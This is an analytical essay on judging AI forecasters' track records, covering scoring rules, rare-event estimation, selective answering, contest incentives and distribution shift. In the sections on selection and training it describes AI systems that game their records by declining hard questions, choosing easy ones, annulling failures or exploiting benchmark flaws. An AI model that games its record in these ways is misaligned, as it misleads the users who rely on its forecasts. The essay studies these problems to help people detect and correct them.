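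A track record could rule out larger errors much sooner. It would take only 93 clean forecasts to exclude the base rate of 3.2%, and an AI whose 0.1% is correct has a 91% chance of producing them. So a moderately long record could show that the drugs with the AI's lowest forecasts are safer than average long before it could show that they are safe enough.

Testers also have to fix the rules for the count in advance. A developer who tweaks the system after every disaster and starts again from zero will eventually get 3,000 clean cases in a row, even if the tweaks do nothing. Testers who want to check their results as they go need a different kind of bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides one for the chance that an AI system's next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can stop as soon as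 the bound falls below their chosen threshold. The basic method assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is easier to arrange for a chatbot than for drug approvals.

### Why a good average score hides the problem

Few of the AI's 1,000 forecasts would be near 0.1%. Suppose 50 are, and that these events really happen 2% of the time. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 happens. Even on average, this twentyfold error worsens the overall Brier score by only about 0.00002. The log score would penalize the error more heavily, but only once one of the events happens.

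Until a disaster happens, a careless forecaster can look better than a careful one. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of catastrophe each year. A forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%, until the first catastrophe. There is about a 50% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first 34 years.

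If people check forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster's best strategy is always to predict one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, at 1.61 compared with 2.12.

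Giving disasters extra weight in the score has a similar effect. Suppose a Brier or log penalty counts $w$ times when the disaster happens and once when it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ then does best by reporting

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

With a weight of 100, a forecaster scores best by reporting a 0.1% risk as about 9%. If the health service followed the advice of a forecaster trained this way, it would reject nearly every safe treatment.

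A scoring rule stays proper if the thresholds are weighted instead, as in the construction behind the Brier and log scores. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives a threshold $t$ the weight $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and larger values put more weight on small probabilities. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when a forecaster says 0%. If $\alpha$ is above about 1.5, the rule penalizes a guess that is ten times too low more than one that is ten times too high.

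Parulekar and Liu used this score to compare methods for estimating how often small language models produce a particular word. Which method scored best depended on $\alpha$. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more heavily, while a less biased method often did best when the penalties were roughly equal. Users therefore need to choose the weights before they see the results, based on how much harm each kind of error would do in their own decision. Parulekar and Liu could also compare the estimates with the true probabilities, which a forecasting record doesn't provide.

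Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores help much, because a classical theorem suggests that the ordinary log score gives the most powerful test for comparing two forecasters. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) replies that weighted scores are useful when someone cares about only one region of outcomes, because a forecast can be good there and poor elsewhere. This applies to the health service, which cares little about how well the AI predicts coin tosses. But a weighted score still needs enough questions in that region, and no weighting can provide evidence about disasters that did not happen.

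### Finding more evidence about rare events

The simplest way to get enough resolved forecasts is to pool many questions about rare events. An AI can answer thousands in a day, so the limit is how many independent questions exist. Canada approved 528 new drugs in twenty years. At that rate, it would take 57 years to collect 1,500, plus up to ten more years for the last questions to resolve. Adding other countries helps only a little, because they mostly approve the same drugs. Adding rare events from other fields, such as bridge collapses or bank failures, makes the pool much bigger but less relevant to drugs.

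Another approach is to split the disaster into steps that are each more common. Suppose a drug damages the liver in three stages. A patient has a 10% chance of reaching the first stage, and a patient who reaches one stage has a 10% chance of reaching the next. The overall risk is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. By observing 225 patients at each step, researchers could estimate each probability to within about 20% of its value, and the product to within about 35%. Estimating the 0.1% directly with the same precision would take about 8,300 patients.

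The saving depends on being able to start partway through. Parulekar and Liu can do this because their cases are simulated, so they can copy the ones that get past one stage and use the copies to start the next. Doctors can't copy patients, so they would have to treat about 22,500 people to see 225 reach the second stage, unless they estimate the last probability from experience with other drugs.

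The steps also have to cover every route to the disaster, and each step's probability must be conditional on the steps before it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a related result about systems that fail only if all their components fail. If the components' failures can depend on each other in any way, clean tests of the separate components give no better guarantee than the same number of clean tests of the whole system.

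Early warning signs help us choose between forecasters only if the forecasters disagree about them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The two groups disagreed strongly about the long-run risks but agreed on many of the short-run questions meant to predict them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023). The answers to the questions they agreed on could not show which group was right about extinction.

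Forecasters can also measure near misses on a continuous scale and extrapolate from them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with prompts designed to get dangerous chemical and biological information from AI models. For each prompt, they measured the probability $p$ of a harmful answer, which may be tiny even if the model normally refuses, and converted it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts.

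They used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler model fitted to all the scores. These are good results for an extrapolation, but an error of up to a factor of ten either way would turn the health service's 0.1% into anything from 0.01% to 1%, a range that spans its threshold. The method also assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the earlier ones.

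Researchers can do better still if they can run the system themselves. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated probabilities of harmful output near 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They sampled from an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrected for the difference. A developer could use this method to help check how often an AI misbehaves, but not to check the AI's forecast about a drug, because nobody can sample real outcomes from a world where harm is more common.

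### Whether anyone can state a small probability

All these methods assume that forecasters mean different things by 0.1% and 0.01%, but people often don't. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. A follow-up asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning. With the new format and examples, the median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

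Experienced forecasters are probably less suggestible, but how much less has to be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed to test whether top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. They also planned to ask forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as lightning.

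The consistency tests are easy to apply to an AI and don't require any outcomes. The health service could ask for the same risk as a percentage, as "1 in X" and as the product of the probabilities of each step leading to it. If the answers were 0.1%, 1 in 50,000 and 0.4%, the service should not rely on any of them. Consistent answers would be a good sign, though they could all be wrong.

Existing tests of AI risk estimates mostly concern larger probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of AI "experts" to estimate risks that nobody can observe directly, and checked the method by having them estimate the success rates of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models tested were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the health service can learn almost nothing from this test about whether the same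 models can distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%.

### How far a record should move a prior

The rule of three leaves out anything the health service already believes about the AI. A Bayesian calculation includes those beliefs by giving each possible error rate a prior probability and updating it after each outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this for safety tests. It finds that 458 clean trials shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1% towards one of 0.5%, and that the number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rates being compared.

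The same arithmetic applies to the AI's 0.1% forecasts. The table compares the hypothesis that they are correct with four other hypotheses about how often such events happen.

| Suspected true rate | Clean forecasts needed to shift the odds tenfold towards 0.1% | Shift back after one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 74 | 32-fold |
| 1% | 255 | 10-fold |
| 0.5% | 574 | 5-fold |
| 0.2% | 2,300 | 2-fold |

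Suppose the health service starts 50% sure that events the AI gives a 0.1% chance happen at that rate. It gives a 20% chance that the true rate is 0.3%, 20% that it is 1%, and 10% that it is 3.2%. Its average estimate of the risk is then 0.63%. If the AI's record includes 50 forecasts of 0.1% and no disasters, the estimate falls to 0.36%, which is still too high to offer the treatment. It takes about 170 such forecasts with no disasters to reach 0.2%.

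This is far fewer than the 1,500 required by the rule of three, because the health service started out half convinced and needs only its average estimate, not a 95% confidence limit, to fall below the threshold. That also makes the conclusion fragile. A disaster on the next forecast would raise the estimate to nearly 0.5%, and it would take almost 300 more clean forecasts to bring it back to 0.2%. Someone who started with 25% trust in the AI instead of 50% would need about 350 clean forecasts to reach the same conclusion.

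## Improving a record by choosing what to predict

A long record of honest forecasts can still mislead if someone chose the questions for how they would score. Suppose a forecaster faces 50 questions with a true probability of 50% and 50 with a true probability of 5%, and reports the true probability every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.25 on each coin toss and $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$ on each rare event. If it answers everything, it averages

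$$\frac{50\times0.25+50\times0.0475}{100}\approx0.149.$$

If the forecaster answers only the questions about rare events, it averages 0.0475, less than a third as much. It knows no more than before and is just as honest.

A calibration test can't detect the difference, because leaving out one group of events doesn't change how often events in the other group happen. Half of the events given a 50% chance happen, as do 5% of those given a 5% chance. Murphy's decomposition shows where the improvement comes from.

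| Questions answered | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0.0506 | 0.1994 | 0.1488 |
| Only the 50 rare events | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The forecaster loses all its discrimination when it leaves out the coin tosses, because it then gives every event it predicts the same probability. Its score still improves because the remaining questions are much less uncertain.

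Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a forecaster should refuse if it wants a low average Brier score. If its average is $p(1-p)$, with $p$ below 50%, any question with a true probability between $p$ and $1-p$ will worsen the average in expectation, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.149, it should refuse everything between 18% and 82%. The range grows as the average improves, and at 0.0475 it runs from 5% to 95%. With an average of 0.149, even an honest forecast between 39% and 61% makes the average worse whether or not the event happens.

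### How selection gets into a record

Forecasters in most tournaments can skip questions. *An IRT forecasting model* argues that people tend to answer questions that are in fields they know or that look easy, so their average Brier scores typically overstate their expertise.

A forecaster that writes its own questions has even more control. It could write 50 questions whose answer is almost certainly yes and 50 whose answer is almost certainly no, then give the first group 98% and the second 2%. If those probabilities are right, its expected Brier score is 0.02, while always giving the base rate would score 0.25. The record would have perfect calibration and excellent discrimination. Readers would recognize that a question about whether the sun will rise is easy, but they might not know that a question about whether a drug will win approval was written after the regulator's advisers had voted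 for it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions* raises the possibility that forecasting firms could learn to ask questions that look harder than they are.

A forecaster can also improve its record by predicting closer to the event. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues point out in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* that a forecast of tomorrow's rain will usually look better than a forecast of next week's. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and is a coin toss for the first 90, after which news makes the answer 99% certain. A forecaster that answers on the first day and updates promptly averages a score of 0.226. One that waits until day 91 scores 0.01, although its forecast comes too late to help anyone who had to decide in the first 90 days.

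A platform can add to the problem by the way it averages over time. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used to average a forecaster's daily scores over the days that a question was actually open. Sempere and Lawsen imagine an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster reports $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are the whole record, but if it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. The expected score is therefore

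$$0.1\,(1-p)^2+0.9\times\tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p\approx74\%$. The honest 10% has an expected score of 0.081, three times as bad as the 0.026 for reporting 74%. Dividing by the planned length of the question instead of its actual length makes the rule proper again. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw, and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper rule.

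Developers can also run many versions of a system and show only the best. If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them gets all ten right. Someone who hears only about that person will think the chance of getting that result by luck was about one in a thousand. This is easy to do with AI, because a new prompt makes a new version. Suppose a developer runs 20 equally good versions on the same 100 questions, and the score differences between any two versions have a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, the figure used earlier for two forecasters. The best version will beat the average by about 0.026 through luck alone, which is more than the 0.02 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

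Finally, someone can remove or reword the failures afterwards. Of the 50 rare events in the basic case, two or three will happen on average, and each adds 0.9025 to the total. If the forecaster finds a reason to annul those questions, its average falls from 0.0475 to 0.0025. Annulling about 5% of the questions would not look suspicious, because Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues. Legitimate reasons are easy to find. In the sample that Bosse and colleagues checked, one question had to be annulled because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection.

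Rewording a forecast can be just as effective. In the table of ten medical forecasts, the only 80% forecast that missed was that company D would begin a trial by 30 September. If the trial began in November, a deadline of 31 December would have made the forecast correct and improved the score for the whole record from 0.16 to 0.10.

### Selection that nobody intended

A forecaster could do all this on purpose, but a selected record doesn't prove bad faith. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who happen to behave in the rewarded way rise to the top, and that those who treat their scores as feedback gradually learn the behaviour. They think something like this happened on Good Judgment Open with a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office within about six months. The crowd's initial probability was too high, as the flawed rule would encourage, but they doubt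 that anyone planned it.

Training an AI can have the same result. If a model's reward is its average score on the questions it answers, its reward is higher whenever it happens to decline a hard one, so training will make declining more common. This can happen even if the model has no notion of a track record. Developers also select when they keep the version that did best on a benchmark. This is a sensible way to build a product, but that version's score on the benchmark then overstates its ability. Paleka and colleagues note more generally that efforts to improve an AI forecaster's benchmark score may unintentionally lead it to exploit the benchmark's weaknesses.

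Users also select which advisers to keep. If the health service tried 16 advisers who were only guessing and dismissed each one after its first mistake, on average one would be left after four yes-or-no questions. The service might then sincerely tell other hospitals that its adviser had never been wrong.

The fix depends on whether training, the developer or the forecaster itself did the selecting. Changing the reward should stop selection by training, but it won't affect a developer who picks the best of 20 versions. A forecaster that deliberately games its record may look for another loophole when one closes. A later section covers the separate problem of a forecaster that stays accurate only until the stakes rise.

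### Playing for first place

Proper scoring rules reward honesty in a forecaster who wants a good score, but many forecasters want the best score, and competing for it can reward dishonesty. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters compete on one event. One believes the event is 80% likely and the other believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

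A forecaster answering many questions can stand out by betting on something that affects all of them. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI in September 2024 that has to forecast American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster works out each probability under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then averages the two. A forecaster that wants to come first picks one party and answers every question as if that party had already won.

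In a numerical example adapted from their toy model, the election is a coin toss. Each of 100 policies has a 2/3 chance of happening if one candidate wins and a 1/3 chance if the other does. Ten forecasters know all this. If all ten honestly give every policy 50%, they tie with a score of 0.25, and each has a 10% chance of winning a prize drawn by lot. Now one of them instead gives every policy a 2/3 chance.

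| | Honest forecaster (50%) | Forecaster who bets on the election (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the bet is right | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| Brier score if the bet is wrong | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.278 |
| Chance of coming first | 10% if all are honest | 48% |

The bet worsens the forecaster's expected score but makes it almost five times as likely to win. Adding more questions about the same election doesn't fix this, because it only makes a lucky bettor's victory more certain. The test has to cover separate events, so that the forecaster must repeat the bet. Over ten elections with 100 policies each, a forecaster that bet every time would come first only about 6% of the time, less often than if it had been honest. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, so that no single event is uncertain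 in all of them.

Contestants do behave like this. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers to "maximize my probability of winning". The winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball modeled what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. It is unclear whether any AI forecaster bets on shared causes. Paleka and colleagues note that current models may not be consistent enough to do so.

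Even with no shared cause, honest forecasting can be a poor way to win a short contest. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments with five questions and 30 other players, in which one player knew the true probability distributions. That player finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting the answers to two questions. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions and 35 players, those most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who changed their answer to the question closest to 50%, choosing 0% or 100% at random. Honest forecasters of the same skill did worse than unskilled ones who got lucky.

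In these simulations the advantage of distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows. But *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that a long contest does not always make forecasters honest, although people who run contests have often assumed that it does. A forecaster who is far ahead benefits from a predictable score, so it does better to move its forecasts towards those of its rivals. In the paper's example, the rivals know nothing and say 50%, while the leader knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance. With 32 or more events, the leader is more likely to win by saying 30% and 70% than by saying 10% and 90%. So the winner of a contest may have given forecasts that were too extreme or too cautious. Monroe and colleagues also show that two rivals will be roughly honest if each has a real chance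 of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will say.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better proper score earns a larger chance of the prize. This restores the incentive to be honest, but sometimes a weaker forecaster wins. A variant runs one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With many events, it almost certainly picks the best forecaster. However, it guarantees honesty only if learning about one event gives a forecaster no information about the others, which rules out the election example. Neither lottery helps if the real reward is reputation, because a hospital that buys whichever AI tops the leaderboard is running a winner-takes-all contest, however the organisers award the prize money.

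### What the remedies stop

The most thorough remedy is to have someone else set the questions and the deadline. ForecastBench publishes its 500 questions at midnight and gives entrants 24 hours to answer, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Entrants can't write easy questions or wait for news, and because the organisers publish every set of forecasts a day later, nobody can change one unnoticed. But the people who set the questions can also choose poorly. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and filter them down to 1,499, and the expert forecasters they hired still judged 17% of a sample to be trivial or uninteresting. Their company, FutureSearch, also builds AI forecasters, so its questions would be more convincing as a test of somebody else's system. Assigned questions also don't stop a developer from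 entering 20 versions of a system.

A forecaster that chooses its own questions can at least log them in advance, with the exact wording, the resolution rule and the probability. If someone else holds the log, the forecaster can't drop or reword its failures later. It can still choose easy questions, or keep 1,024 logs and publish one. The log therefore has to list the version of the system being used and every other version the developer is testing. A developer who has already chosen the version with the best record can test it again on new questions, since luck on the old ones won't carry over.

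Coverage rules limit what a forecaster can gain by skipping questions. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer 95% of the questions and fills in any missing forecast at 50%. In the basic case, under the 95% rule alone, a forecaster that skipped five coin tosses would improve its average only from 0.149 to 0.143. Filling in the missing forecasts removes even that gain, because each one then scores 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. Skipping a true coin toss therefore does not change the average, and a forecaster that skipped all 50 would still average 0.149.

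Filling blanks with 50% is much less suitable for rare events. Suppose an AI has no information about a new drug beyond the 3.2% base rate for withdrawals. If it leaves the question blank to show this, it scores 0.25, but if it states the base rate, it can expect to score 0.031. The AI therefore has an incentive to give a number for every drug, and the health service can no longer tell which numbers are based on any research. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling blanks with the crowd's median forecast instead. The base rate could fill the blank when a question has no crowd forecast.

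Another remedy is to adjust scores for difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench gives less credit for success on easy questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. In the basic case, if the market's probabilities matched the true ones, an honest forecaster's expected adjusted score would be zero whichever questions it chose.

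Real market prices can differ from the true probabilities, which leaves some room to improve a score by selecting questions. Dominus found that the average ForecastBench entry does best relative to the market on questions where the price is least certain. Its performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the questions with the most and least certain prices, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market, although the difference was only 0.013 among the strongest entries. An entrant free to choose could therefore improve even its adjusted score by answering questions with prices near 50%.

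Where there is no market, statisticians can estimate difficulty from the forecasters' results. The simplest such model comes from school testing. It gives person $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and question $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and sets

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\theta_i-\delta_j.$$

Merkle and colleagues adapted this approach to probability forecasts. Their statistical model assumes that the absence of an answer is uninformative once the available answers are taken into account. Deliberate selection breaks that assumption. An AI that answers only when it has inside knowledge will look able in general, because the data leave out the questions it would have got wrong. Merkle and colleagues doubted that the assumption held for their full data set of 1,593 people, so they analysed 241 who had answered nearly every question. They acknowledge that these frequent forecasters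 undoubtedly differ from the rest.

A score relative to other forecasters also adjusts for difficulty, but it can discourage forecasters from answering questions even when they know the answer. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Saying 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters usually beat the crowd by 0.05 or more, so answering would lower a good forecaster's average. This is bad for the health service, which wants this kind of knowledge.

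Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them fixes that problem but rewards copying. If two rivals say 40% and 60%, a forecaster that copies their average and says 50% scores 0.25, while the rivals' scores average 0.26. The copier gains 0.01 on every such question without knowing anything about it. Comparing the forecaster with the crowd's combined forecast, or with a market price, removes this gain.

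The comparison can also reveal value that an ordinary score would miss. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four language models on 4,974 past questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. After calibration, the best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing ones alone by 3.4%, and the models contributed more where few people had traded or forecast. Because the questions were about past events, some of the gain could come from outcomes that had leaked to the models.

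Random audits are useful when a forecaster must be free to decline questions. The tester picks some of the declined questions at random, requires answers to them and gives those answers extra weight. In the basic case, auditing 10 of the 50 declined coin tosses and counting each five times brings the average back to 0.149. Audits work less well for rare disasters. Suppose an AI declined 1,000 questions, and three of them ended in disasters that it would have called nearly impossible. An audit of 100 would miss all three 73% of the time. An audit also can't cover questions that the forecaster never wrote down.

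### The case for letting a forecaster decline

An AI is often right to decline a question. Suppose it knows a lot about 40 of 100 drugs, and on those its Brier score is 0.10 better than the base rate's. On the other 60 it is 0.05 worse. If the health service uses every forecast, it does better than the base rate by an average of 0.01 per drug. If the AI can recognise the 60 and decline them, so that the service uses the base rate for those, the average gain rises to 0.04. If a rule forced the AI to answer every question, its record would not show that it can recognise which ones to decline.

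*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of letting a system decline questions to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against refusals to answer. Researchers usually report the results as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is its average error on those. To draw the curve, the tester ranks the questions by the system's confidence and calculates the risk as the system answers more of them, starting with the most confident. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that accuracy on answered questions alone doesn't show how many questions the system declined, and that testers should compare systems at the same coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on scientific claims, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage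 and the area under the whole curve.

For probability forecasts, the error has to be relative to a reference. Otherwise a forecaster can improve its curve through the same selection as before. The table compares the forecaster from the basic case, which answers questions about rare events first, with the AI that knows about 40 drugs. The reference is the appropriate base rate for each question, and negative numbers are better.

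| Coverage | Basic case: Brier score | Basic case: relative to base rates | Drug AI: relative to base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.048 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 70% | 0.105 | 0 | −0.036 |
| 100% | 0.149 | 0 | −0.010 |

The first forecaster has no information beyond the base rates on any question, so its curve is flat when its score is measured against those rates. The raw Brier score makes it look as if it can identify which questions to avoid, but only the drug AI has a reason to decline any.

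Some studies also compare a system with an ideal curve. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio et al., 2026) describes this curve as the result of ranking forecasts by their actual errors. No honest forecaster of yes-or-no events could reach it. When an event with a true 5% chance happens, the 5% forecast has a huge error, but nobody could have known in advance to leave that question out.

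In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's past results relative to the existing forecast were more informative than its stated confidence, so those results may be a better guide to when an AI should answer. Before asking about the treatment, the health service could use the AI's record on similar questions to set its own rule for when the AI should decline to answer.

If an AI earned its record by answering only when it had good grounds, the record supports its forecasts only while that rule is followed. When the AI declines a question about a new treatment, a doctor may be tempted to press it for a number anyway. It might well say 0.1%, but its record would contain no forecasts that it had first declined to make.

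## Carrying a record over to new kinds of questions

A record gives an AI's average score on the questions it answered, but a user needs to know how well it will do on hers. A difference between the two mixes of questions is called a distribution shift. People go beyond a record mainly by asking about a new subject or a longer horizon, but a forecast that the AI would normally decline to make also lies outside its record, even if the subject is familiar.

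To correct for the shift, she can sort the questions into kinds. Let $L_k$ be the AI's average loss on kind $k$, $p_k$ that kind's share of the record, and $q_k$ its share of her questions. The record estimates $\sum_k p_kL_k$, but she needs $\sum_k q_kL_k$. She can get it by giving each old forecast the weight

$$w_k=\frac{q_k}{p_k}=\frac{\text{target frequency}}{\text{record frequency}},$$

because $\sum_k p_kw_kL_k=\sum_k q_kL_k$. This assumes that the AI is as good at each kind of question now as it was on the record.

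Suppose 50 of the AI's 1,000 forecasts were about medicine. Of the forecasts the health service wants, 80% are about medicine and the rest are about budgets and staffing, which the AI handles about as well as its other subjects.

| Kind of question | Share of record | Share of new questions | Weight | Brier improvement on base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5% | 80% | 16 | −0.01 |
| Everything else | 95% | 20% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

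In the raw record, the AI improves on the base rates by 0.047. After reweighting, it improves on them by only 0.002, so it is of almost no use to the health service.

The new figure is also much less certain, because it depends mainly on 50 forecasts. A weighted record is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

forecasts of equal weight, which comes to 78 here. If the improvement varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.05.

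Reweighting can't be used when a kind of question is missing from the record, because $p_k$ is then zero and the weight is undefined. If a tenth of the user's questions are of a missing kind, the AI's Brier score on them could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall average could fall anywhere in a range 0.1 wide. If the new treatment is unlike anything on the record, the user can't judge the 0.1% forecast by reweighting.

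Whether the treatment counts as a missing kind depends on how finely the health service sorts its questions. A kind as broad as "medicine" includes both the date of a drug's approval and the chance that it kills people. Narrower kinds make the comparison fairer but contain fewer forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues faced this trade-off when they combined language models' forecasts with existing ones from nine sources. If a source had $n$ resolved questions, they gave its own history a weight of $n/(n+50)$ and gave the remaining weight to the combined history of all sources.

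The same rule would give equal weight to the AI's 50 medical forecasts and its whole record, which leads to an estimated improvement of about 0.02 on medical questions. If the AI had made no medical forecasts, the estimate would be 0.047. The rule assumes that any kind of question missing from the record resembles the others, but the health service needs to find out whether medical questions do.

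### Calibration within groups

Good overall calibration can also hide differences between kinds of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives every event a 70% chance. Half of the events are of a kind that happens 90% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that happens 50% of the time. Out of 100 events, 45 of the first kind and 25 of the second happen, for a total of 70, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But its forecasts are 20 percentage points too low for a user who asks only about the first kind, and 20 points too high for one who asks only about the second.

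With small probabilities this can be dangerous. Suppose an AI gives every drug a 0.1% chance of disaster. Nine drugs in ten closely resemble old ones and have a true risk of 0.01%, while the tenth works in a new way and has a risk of 0.91%. The average risk is 0.1%, as the AI predicted, but the risk for every drug of the new type is well above the health service's 0.2% threshold.

A stronger requirement is that the forecasts be calibrated within each group $g$ in some collection of groups:

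$$P(\text{event happens}\mid\text{forecast}=p,\ \text{question in }g)=p.$$

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) calls this multicalibration. The paper deals with fairness, since a predictor can be calibrated for a whole population while being consistently wrong about a minority. The groups may overlap, so one drug can count as a cancer drug, an injection and a new type of drug.

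Developers usually achieve multicalibration with a loop. A program called an auditor searches for the group whose forecasts differ most from the observed frequencies. The software then shifts the forecasts for that group, and the auditor searches again. In the 70% example, the auditor would find the two groups, and the software would move their forecasts to 90% and 50%.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees apply only to groups that somebody listed in advance or that the auditor flagged. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of facts used to define them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a drug define more than a million combinations, and a record of 1,000 forecasts leaves nearly all of them empty.

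According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), multicalibration is possible exactly when there is a "weak agnostic learner" for the groups, an algorithm that can at least roughly find any pattern in the outcomes that one of the groups contains. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) removes the need to name the groups by finding clusters of similar cases in the data. But correcting the forecasts for a cluster still requires cases whose outcomes are known. If the first drugs of a new type came out last year, nobody can yet correct the forecasts of their ten-year risks.

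### When growth stops

AI forecasters' accuracy varies with the kind of question. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news improved their forecasts in some domains but made them worse in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They had computer players compete, stopped each game early on, and gave the models a written report on the game. The models then forecast quantities such as a civilization's treasury or number of cities at seven later points in the game. Each forecast gave five percentiles, from the 10th (by the model's estimate, the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below this value) to the 90th.

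Merrill and colleagues scored each model with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the outcome be below $z$?", so it is a proper score for a whole distribution. They then compared each model's average score with its general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks.

The reported rank correlation between model capability and forecasting performance was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better. With only 28 models, the 95% interval at the longest horizon runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so it barely excludes zero.

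Most of the reversal came from the 90th percentile. More capable models raised it in line with the growth they were shown, while their 10th percentile stayed about the same. CRPS includes a penalty for each percentile. For a 90th percentile $z$ and an outcome $y$, the penalty is $0.9(y-z)$ if the outcome is higher and $0.1(z-y)$ if it is lower.

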